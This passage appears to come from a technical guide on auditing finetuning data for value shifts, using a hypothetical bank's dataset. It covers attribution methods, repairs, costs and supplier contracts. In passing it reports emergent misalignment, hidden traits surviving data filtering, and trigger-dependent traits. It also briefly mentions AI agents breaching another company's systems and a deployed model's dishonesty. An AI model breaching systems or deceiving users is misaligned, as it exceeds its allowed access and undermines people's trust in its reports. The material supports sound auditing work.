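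The original model named the elephant 17% of the time. Leaving out the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants raised this to 80%, while leaving out the 27% that pushed hardest towards them lowered it almost to zero. Leaving out random numbers made little difference. As with subliminal learning, nobody could have found these effects by reading the data. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between training runs with different seeds, so a list of suspicious tokens from one run may not apply to the next.

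### Why a ranking is not an explanation

Every behaviour has a most influential example, so a ranking of the bank's answers would have something at the top even if the shift came mainly from finetuning in general. The ranking also doesn't explain why the opposing examples at the bottom failed to prevent the shift. For example, OLMo 2's preference data contained many pairs that rewarded refusing harmful requests, and the model still learned to comply.

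Retraining can test whether the top-ranked examples caused the shift. If they did, a model trained without them should shift less than one trained without an equal number of random examples. This shows whether removing the top-ranked examples reduces the shift, but not why examples pushing the other way had less effect.

Paulo and colleagues ran this test on OLMo 3 7B with 5,900 examples of bad career advice, retraining 12 times for each condition. The model trained on all the data gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The influence scores were therefore informative, but the top examples caused only a small part of the misalignment. The researchers couldn't find out what made the top examples influential.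 Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples for those qualities worked less well than using the influence scores.

Rosser and Lee report a more discouraging result in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They first tested their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

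| How they chose what to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

When the source of trouble was obvious, the methods that need little compute worked, and the judge worked best. Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to about 25,000 ordinary finetuning examples for OLMo 3. They looked at seven behaviours, including a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides. For almost all of them, removing the top 10% or 25% of examples was no better than removing examples at random. Refusal of harmful requests was the clear exception.

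The model's habit of telling users that their feelings are valid was especially hard to remove. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained wording of that kind, but removing 10% of the data didn't reduce the habit at all. Models trained only on coding problems also leaned liberal.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant persona with all these habits, and that almost any finetuning for conversation brings it out. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence. They searched a million web documents from an open collection of training text for the sources of features behind misaligned personas, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If the bank's shift has a similar origin, the bank's finetuning file may contain only what triggered it.

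The bank is in a somewhat better position than Rosser and Lee because it starts from a finished assistant. Their starting model gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5% of the time, so much of the change they measured was probably the model learning to act as an assistant. Still, theirs is the most direct test of whether attribution can remove a political lean, and the attempt failed.

If removing the suspected examples doesn't eliminate the value shift, the ranking may be wrong, or the remaining examples may have the same effect. Training on the suspected examples alone helps distinguish these cases. When Paulo and colleagues trained on just 5% of the bad advice, one selection led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time and another only 20%.

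Another option is to rewrite the responses in the suspect examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to find the 2.5% of examples that most affected whether a model admits that a question has no reliable answer. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses had a strong effect, larger than that of rewriting random examples. For the bank, rewriting the suspect answers may therefore be a better repair than deleting them. But it is a poor test of what caused the original shift, because the new responses also affect the model's behaviour.

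### Testing a suspect source at the bank

Suppose attribution points to the 400 answers from old chat logs. The bank could replace them with 400 routine pairs, to keep the dataset the same size, and retrain with the same recipe. For comparison, it could do the same with a random 400 of the 1,000 answers about financial trouble. Both replacements change the mixture, which can itself affect behaviour, so the comparison matters more than either result alone.

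Showing which part of a dataset caused a shift is much harder than showing that the dataset caused it. If the shift after subtracting the control was −0.07 at first, −0.06 after the random replacement and −0.03 without the chat logs, the logs appear to be responsible for much of it. But the difference between the two replacements is only 0.03, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.047 for 196 prompts and three runs of each kind, under the assumptions used for the trial runs. The bank would need about 1,000 prompts and five runs of each kind to reduce the margin to 0.029.

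The bank should also choose its attribution method before it sees any results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A supplier accused of slanting the data would have a reason to pick a method this way, and so would the team that hired the supplier.

### What the bank can compute before training

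The bank can do some of this with the original model alone. It can calculate the score gradient and every example's loss gradient at the original weights, then use them to estimate how one training step on each example would change the score. The sum of these estimates is a rough forecast for the whole file, because the gradients change as the model learns. The bank can also rank its examples with an LLM judge or a persona vector for sternness. Goodfire's forecasting method for preference data also identifies the clusters of examples behind each predicted change.

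Influence functions and Goodfire's probe require a trained model, and finetuning it on the data first can make a large difference. Long and Paulo's elephant results used scores from a model that had already been trained on all the numbers. With scores from the original model, leaving out the numbers that pushed against elephants raised the rate only to between 25% and 28%, however many they left out. Leaving out the numbers that pushed towards elephants still lowered the rate sharply. Scores from before training can therefore be useful, but the bank will have trial-run models anyway and should calculate the scores on those.

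If the bank finetunes a closed model such as Gemini, it has to calculate gradient or activation scores on an open-weight model instead, which is risky because the scores can differ between models. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, while scores from different models usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 on one dataset and sometimes negatively on two others. With a closed model, the bank would do better to retrain several times, leaving out a different source each time.

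## A practical audit protocol

An audit works best as a fixed sequence of steps in which each result determines what the auditor does next. The protocol in the table below is a proposal, not an industry standard. Researchers have tested most of its parts separately, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

Published procedures partly overlap with this protocol. Egler and colleagues gave an auditing agent the training data and both models, but asked it to look for deliberate attacks. Graham and colleagues propose a way to measure how far a shift spreads and how much finetuning adds to few-shot prompting. Their method doesn't cover where the data came from, how to choose a reference standard or whether to use the model.

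### The ten steps

| Step | Input | Who is responsible | Output | When to stop or go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the standard | The assistant's purpose, a draft policy, comments from customers and experts | The owner of the policy | A dated list of values to teach, subjects to leave alone and tolerances | Nobody counts stances until the owner has signed it |
| 2. Record origins | Data files, supplier documents, generation prompts | The data team | A source label for every example | Hold back any batch whose origin nobody can explain |
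| 3. Measure stances | A codebook, an LLM judge, human labels for a random sample | The auditor | Corrected shares by topic and source, with margins of error | Correct factual errors at once; flag any share clearly outside its tolerance |
| 4. Search for unlisted patterns | Half of the data and a comparison set | The auditor | New codebook questions, tested on the other half | The policy's owner adopts or rejects each value found |
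| 5. Forecast | The original model and representative examples | The auditor | Written predictions and extra test subjects | Go on to a trial run, whatever the forecast |
| 6. Make a trial run | The final mixture, the production recipe, control data | Engineers train, the auditor tests | The shift on each group of subjects | Pass, trace the shift, or collect more evidence |
| 7. Trace the shift | Trial models and source labels | The auditor | A suspect group of examples | Repair it if replacing it reduces the shift more than replacing random examples |
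| 8. Repair | The suspect group | The data team | A new version of the dataset | Repeat the stance count and trial run; after two failed repairs, find another source |
| 9. Decide | All results, including failed runs | A senior manager outside the data team | Approval, approval for limited uses, or rejection | No approval while a required test is missing |
| 10. Record | Everything above | The auditor | A datasheet and an audit report | Name the events that will trigger the next audit |

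The written standard has to include the tolerances, so that nobody can adjust them to fit a result. The hypothetical bank might allow 10 percentage points for the share of stance A answers (those that stress the customer's responsibility) in any source or topic. For shifts on subjects that finetuning should leave alone, it might allow 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. The trial run then has three possible outcomes:

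- **Pass:** the whole 95% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05.
- **Fail:** the estimate is outside that range and the interval excludes zero.
- **Unclear:** anything else. The bank adds runs or questions, and rejects the dataset if the result is still unclear when the budget runs out.

This rule is deliberately strict. A dataset can't pass on a small test with a wide margin of error, so nobody can get one approved by testing it badly.

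### What different levels of access allow

An auditor who works for a supplier or a regulator may have access only to the data. A customer of a closed finetuning service can also train and query models, and an organisation with open weights can read and change activations too.

| Task | Data only | Finetuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record origins, count stances, search for patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
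| Forecast by reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few-shot preview | Only on a substitute model | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast from activations | Only on a substitute model | Only on a substitute model | Yes |
| Trial run and behavioural diff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trace a shift | No | By retraining without one source at a time | Also by gradients and activations |
| Rebalance, rewrite, remove or mix | Yes, but without testing the result | Yes | Yes |
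| Inoculation prompting | No | Yes, if the service accepts system prompts in the data | Yes |
| Preventative steering | No | No | Yes |
| Strongest possible finding | The data departs from the standard | The model shifted on the subjects tested | The same, plus evidence of changes inside the model |

An auditor who has only the data gains the most from access to a finetuning service, because they can then measure a shift instead of predicting it. Access to the weights adds less for most of the bank's questions.

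*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) provides some support for this view. The researchers trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see. For estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, extra queries and computation helped more than access to the model's internals. For detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response, internal access was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, most of the benefit of internal access came from the first layer that the researchers opened up.

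None of these tasks measures a value shift, and the first two used small classifiers. But an average stance is more like a gap between groups than a lie, so the bank would probably gain more from another 500 test questions than from access to activations, unless it suspects a hidden trait in model-written data.

### Choosing a repair

The bank has six main ways of repairing a dataset, and the evidence for them is uneven.

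| Repair | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing: change the proportions of stances | Balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 by 0.05, one-sided ones by 0.20 | Balanced data can still move a model |
| Rewriting: keep the prompts, replace the responses | Rewriting the most influential 2.5% of examples worked much better than deleting them | The new writer has values too |
| Removal: delete the suspect examples | It worked when a judge could recognise the bad examples | It usually failed for broad habits and political lean |
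| Mixing in generic data | It weakened two deliberately slanted economics datasets | The effect was very uneven |
| Inoculation prompting: ask for the unwanted trait during training only | It reduced traits that researchers had planted | It had mixed results on faults that arose naturally |
| Preventative steering: push activations towards the trait during training only | It also reduced planted traits | It needs open weights and a clean direction for the trait |

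Mixing is the only repair that Graham and colleagues tested on ideological shifts. With equal amounts of economics and generic data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its average shift and remained significantly shifted in all ten categories. The right-leaning model remained shifted only on the environment (−0.10) and science and technology (−0.04). Its −0.32 shift on criminal justice disappeared.

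Mixing also made the right-leaning model's answers less extreme. On questions that invite far-right views, its extremity score fell from 0.40 to 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the original model. The researchers didn't repeat the matching test with far-left questions, so there is no good evidence on whether mixing moderates the left-leaning model's worst answers.

The bank shouldn't expect as much from mixing in clean examples, because its file already has three routine pairs for every answer about financial trouble. Mixing can also strengthen a trait that depends on a trigger, so the bank should test for triggers again afterward.

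Removal has drawbacks even when it works. Anthropic's removal of business-skills training from Claude Opus 4.8 may be an example. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi notes that the model did somewhat worse on prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), computer use and adversarial situations, and thinks the removal is the likely cause. *Concept Influence* describes a similar trade-off in a dataset of real conversations. With more training on it, the model followed instructions better but scored worse for "evil" behaviour.

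Removal is least reliable for hidden traits in model-written data. Anthropic reports that these traits can survive rigorous filtering. Replacing the answers with new ones from an unrelated model or a person works better.

To use inoculation prompting, the bank would add an instruction such as "Answer as a strict lender who blames the customer" to the stern examples during training. A customer message that resembles this instruction could make the model stern again, so the bank would also need to test for that.

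Rewriting is the best first choice for most of the bank's data. It keeps the real customer questions, can follow the written policy directly, and works with any level of access. Removal makes sense for a source that nobody can trust. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering are worth trying when the bank must keep the examples unchanged, for instance because the wording is legally required.

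### Carrying the bank's audit to a decision

Under the bank's draft policy, 800 of its 1,000 answers about financial trouble should take stance A, while a panel of debt advisers expected 300. Suppose the head of customer policy notices this gap and revises the policy before anyone counts how many answers take stance A. The new version says an answer should stress the customer's responsibility only when the customer could reasonably have avoided the problem. Two employees apply this rule to a sample of the questions without seeing the answers and conclude that about 45% of answers should take stance A, with little difference between sources.

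The auditor's corrected share is 46%, which meets the standard. But the share is 70%, give or take 10 points, among answers from old chat logs. The pattern search shows that short, misspelled questions, most of them from the same logs, get sterner answers. In the few-shot preview, answers about rent arrears become sterner, while answers about criminal sentencing don't change.

The bank could rewrite the 400 chat-log answers, but at five minutes each this would take 33 hours. Testing whether they matter first takes less time. Engineers train five adapted models and five controls, and the auditor asks them 1,000 questions on subjects that finetuning should leave alone. The average shift relative to the controls is −0.07, towards individual responsibility, with an interval from about −0.10 to −0.04, so the dataset fails the audit.

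The engineers trace the shift by running the replacement test on the chat logs, training five models on each version of the file. The shift is −0.03 without the logs and −0.06 after the random replacement. That difference is barely larger than its margin of error, but together with the stance count it makes the logs the obvious place to start.

Dropping the logs isn't enough, because the interval around −0.03, from −0.059 to −0.001, extends past the tolerance. Staff therefore rewrite the 400 answers to follow the new policy. Five models trained on the repaired file shift by −0.01 on average, with an interval from about −0.04 to +0.02, so the dataset passes.

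The bank approves the assistant for explaining products and helping customers in financial trouble, but not for deciding who gets a loan. It deploys one of the five tested models because a sixth run with the same data could turn out differently, and nobody would have measured its shift.

If the 1,000 questions cover ten subjects equally, the margin of error for a single subject is about 0.055. The bank has good evidence that the average shift is small, but the approval has to state that the test could have missed a moderate shift on one subject.

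### What the audit costs

Computing is the smaller part of the cost. Thinking Machines, a company that offers finetuning of open-weight models, charges $4.10 per million training tokens for Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model, according to its price list, *Models & Pricing*. Three training passes over the bank's 4,000 pairs, at 500 tokens each, use 6 million tokens and cost about $25 a run. The same run on GPT-4.1 would cost $150 at the rate in OpenAI's *Pricing*, but OpenAI no longer accepts new finetuning customers.

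Writing and judging one test answer costs about 0.6 cents, assuming the answer is 300 tokens long and the judge is GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model. The hours in the table are rough estimates.

| Part of the audit | Staff hours | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and origins | 24 | None |
| Stance count | 32 | $10 |
| Pattern search and forecast | 12 | $20 |
| Trial run: ten models, 1,000 questions | 36 | $311 |
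| Tracing: ten more models | 8 | $306 |
| Rewriting 400 answers, five more models | 40 | $153 |
| Decision and records | 12 | None |
| **Total** | **164** | **$800** |

The audit takes 164 hours of staff time, which costs $12,300 at $75 an hour, about 15 times the computing bill. One person would need 130 hours just to read the whole file. If the dataset had passed its first trial run, the audit would have taken 116 hours and about $340 of computing.

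For a very small dataset, testing can cost much more than training. Graham and colleagues finetuned 22 versions of GPT-4.1 on about 3.2 million tokens in total, which would cost about $79 at the listed price. The tokens for their main evaluation would cost between $570 and $850, depending on how many went through finetuned models.

### Screening many datasets

The bank has a single dataset, so it should always make a trial run. A company that finetunes models for a hundred clients may not have the resources to make one for every dataset. It could begin with automated screens: an uncorrected stance count, an open-ended reading by several language models, and a few-shot preview. If any screen flags a possible problem, the company makes a trial run.

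How far to trust such a flag depends on the base rate, meaning how common slanted datasets are to begin with. Suppose 5 of the 100 datasets are slanted, and the screen catches 80% of slanted datasets but also flags 10% of the others. It flags 4 slanted datasets and 9.5 sound ones on average, or 13.5 in total, so only about 30% of its flags are right. In general,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

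where $b$ is the base rate, $s$ is the share of slanted datasets that the screen catches, and $f$ is the share of sound ones that it wrongly flags. The same screen is much more or less convincing at other base rates.

| Slanted datasets per 100 | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Slanted datasets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 7% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 30% | 1 |
| 20 | 24 | 67% | 4 |

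A flag is therefore a reason to test a dataset, not to reject it or accuse its supplier. If a trial run catches 90% of the slanted datasets it tests and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones, it will fail about 4.1 of the 13.5 flagged datasets, and about 88% of those that fail will actually be slanted.

Screening first also saves time and money. Once the test questions exist, a trial run like the bank's takes about 19 staff hours and $310 of computing. Automated screens might take two hours and $20 per dataset. Screening all 100 datasets and doing trial runs only for the flagged ones would take about 460 hours and $6,200, compared with 1,900 hours and $31,000 for trial runs on all 100.

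The threshold for flagging a model also matters. With every tool available, the agent that Egler and colleagues built caught 56.2% of harmful models at a 1% false-alarm rate and 60.1% at a 5% rate. If 5 in 100 models were harmful, loosening the threshold would catch only 0.2 more of them and add 3.8 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct would fall from 75% to 39%.

In the example, one slanted dataset in five never reaches a trial run. The screens share some weaknesses, so they will miss some kinds of dataset more often than others. None of them is good at detecting a hidden trait in model-written text, and a stance count for political questions would find nothing in answers about country music. The detection rate could average 80% and still be near zero for datasets like these.

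The company can reduce this risk in three ways:

- Make a trial run regardless of the screens if a related or unknown model wrote the data, if the supplier is new, or if the assistant will advise people on money, health, law or politics.
- Make trial runs for a random tenth of the datasets that the screens pass. This will rarely catch the slanted one in any given hundred, but over time it shows how many the screens miss. If 100 such trial runs find no slant, the true rate is probably below 3%.
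- Test the screens on data with known effects. Graham and colleagues have released their training data and test questions, so the company can check whether its screens flag the country-music answers. Ye and colleagues have also released their datasets, though most of the behaviours these produce aren't political or moral views.

The last of these matters most at the start, because the 80% and 10% in the example are assumptions. A company has to measure the rates for its own screens.

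### Independence and supplier contracts

The auditor shouldn't report to the team that built the dataset or earn anything if the dataset is approved. At the bank, the internal audit department could do the work if it has the technical skill. Otherwise the bank can hire an outside firm, but not the supplier of the data.

Goyal and colleagues describe a tension between access and independence, since auditors working inside an AI company have extensive access, while outside auditors are more independent but see less. Outside auditors aren't always independent, however. After OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information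 from their report.

The bank's agreement with its auditor should avoid these restrictions by letting the auditor choose the test questions, access every model from the trial run, and record disagreements that the data team can't edit. The data team shouldn't see the test questions beforehand, since it could write training examples that help the model pass them.

Contracts with data suppliers also need specific terms, because the bank can't reconstruct a batch's history after delivery. They should require the supplier to:

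- name the exact version of any model that wrote, selected or ranked examples, and hand over the prompts;
- attach a source label to every example;
- say whether it made the data for another client;
- allow trial runs on a sample before the bank accepts the batch;
- rewrite or replace a batch that fails a test agreed in advance.

A supplier may refuse to hand over its prompts because they are trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another, such as more queries for less access to the model. The bank could similarly accept a batch without its prompts if the supplier provides a larger sample for trial runs. However large the sample, the bank would still need to know which model wrote the data in order to judge the risk of a hidden trait.

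### What to record

The usual record for a dataset is a datasheet, which explains why the dataset exists, what it contains, how it was collected and processed, and who maintains it. For an audit of values, the bank should add the signed standard, the codebook, the judge's version and error rates, the test questions, the training settings and the results of every run. Leaving out the failed runs would make the final pass look more convincing than it is.

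The record should also include the instructions and materials that any auditing agent received, because these can change its findings. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving the auditing tool Petri a codebase to work with sometimes reduced how much of the target behaviour it drew out of a model, and that giving it transcripts of the model's earlier behaviour brought no convincing benefit. If the bank gives its agent more material after a repair than before, the bank can't tell whether a cleaner result comes from the repair or from the new material.

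A short public summary would also be useful. It should state the standard, the subjects tested, the size of the largest shift found, and the smallest shift the test could detect. The bank can publish all this without revealing customer data or the test questions.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit applies to one dataset, one original model and one training recipe. If any of these changes, the bank has to repeat some of the steps.

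| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or rewritten examples | Origins and stance count for the new examples, then a trial run on the full file |
| Same examples in a new mixture | Stance count for the full file and a trial run, with questions that include the features of each source |
| New original model | Forecast and trial run, with new controls |
| New training method, settings or system prompt | Trial run |
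| New use, such as helping to decide on loans | The whole audit, starting with the standard and any new legal duties |
| No deliberate change | The test questions once a year, and after a cluster of complaints |

Small additions matter too, since slanted examples have shifted a model's views when they made up only 2% of the training data, which for the bank would be 80 pairs. A trial run costs only about $25, so the bank can afford one after almost any change and reserve human labelling for changes to more than about 1% of the file.

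Organisations sometimes have no choice but to switch to a new original model. OpenAI gave three months' notice that it will shut down GPT-4.1, and all the models customers have finetuned from it, on 14 January 2027. An organisation that relies on a finetuned GPT-4.1 will have to finetune a replacement or move to another provider by then. Services can also retire open-weight models. Thinking Machines retired Llama 3.3 70B in June 2026, although anyone with the weights can still run it elsewhere.

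An audit on the old model won't show whether the same data is safe on the new one. Finetuning on the right-leaning economics answers moved GPT-4.1 about five times as far as Gemma-3, so the same data could shift a new model much more than the old one. OpenAI advises customers changing models to run representative requests on both and compare outputs, latency and cost. The bank can add its value questions to that comparison at little extra expense.

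The yearly test is meant to catch effects that the audit missed. Even a leading developer can discover such an effect late. Ye and colleagues report that the dishonesty linked to Claude Opus 4.7's business-skills data was discovered after the model was in use. The bank should therefore also read a random sample of real conversations, with customers' details removed, and turn any worrying pattern into new test questions.
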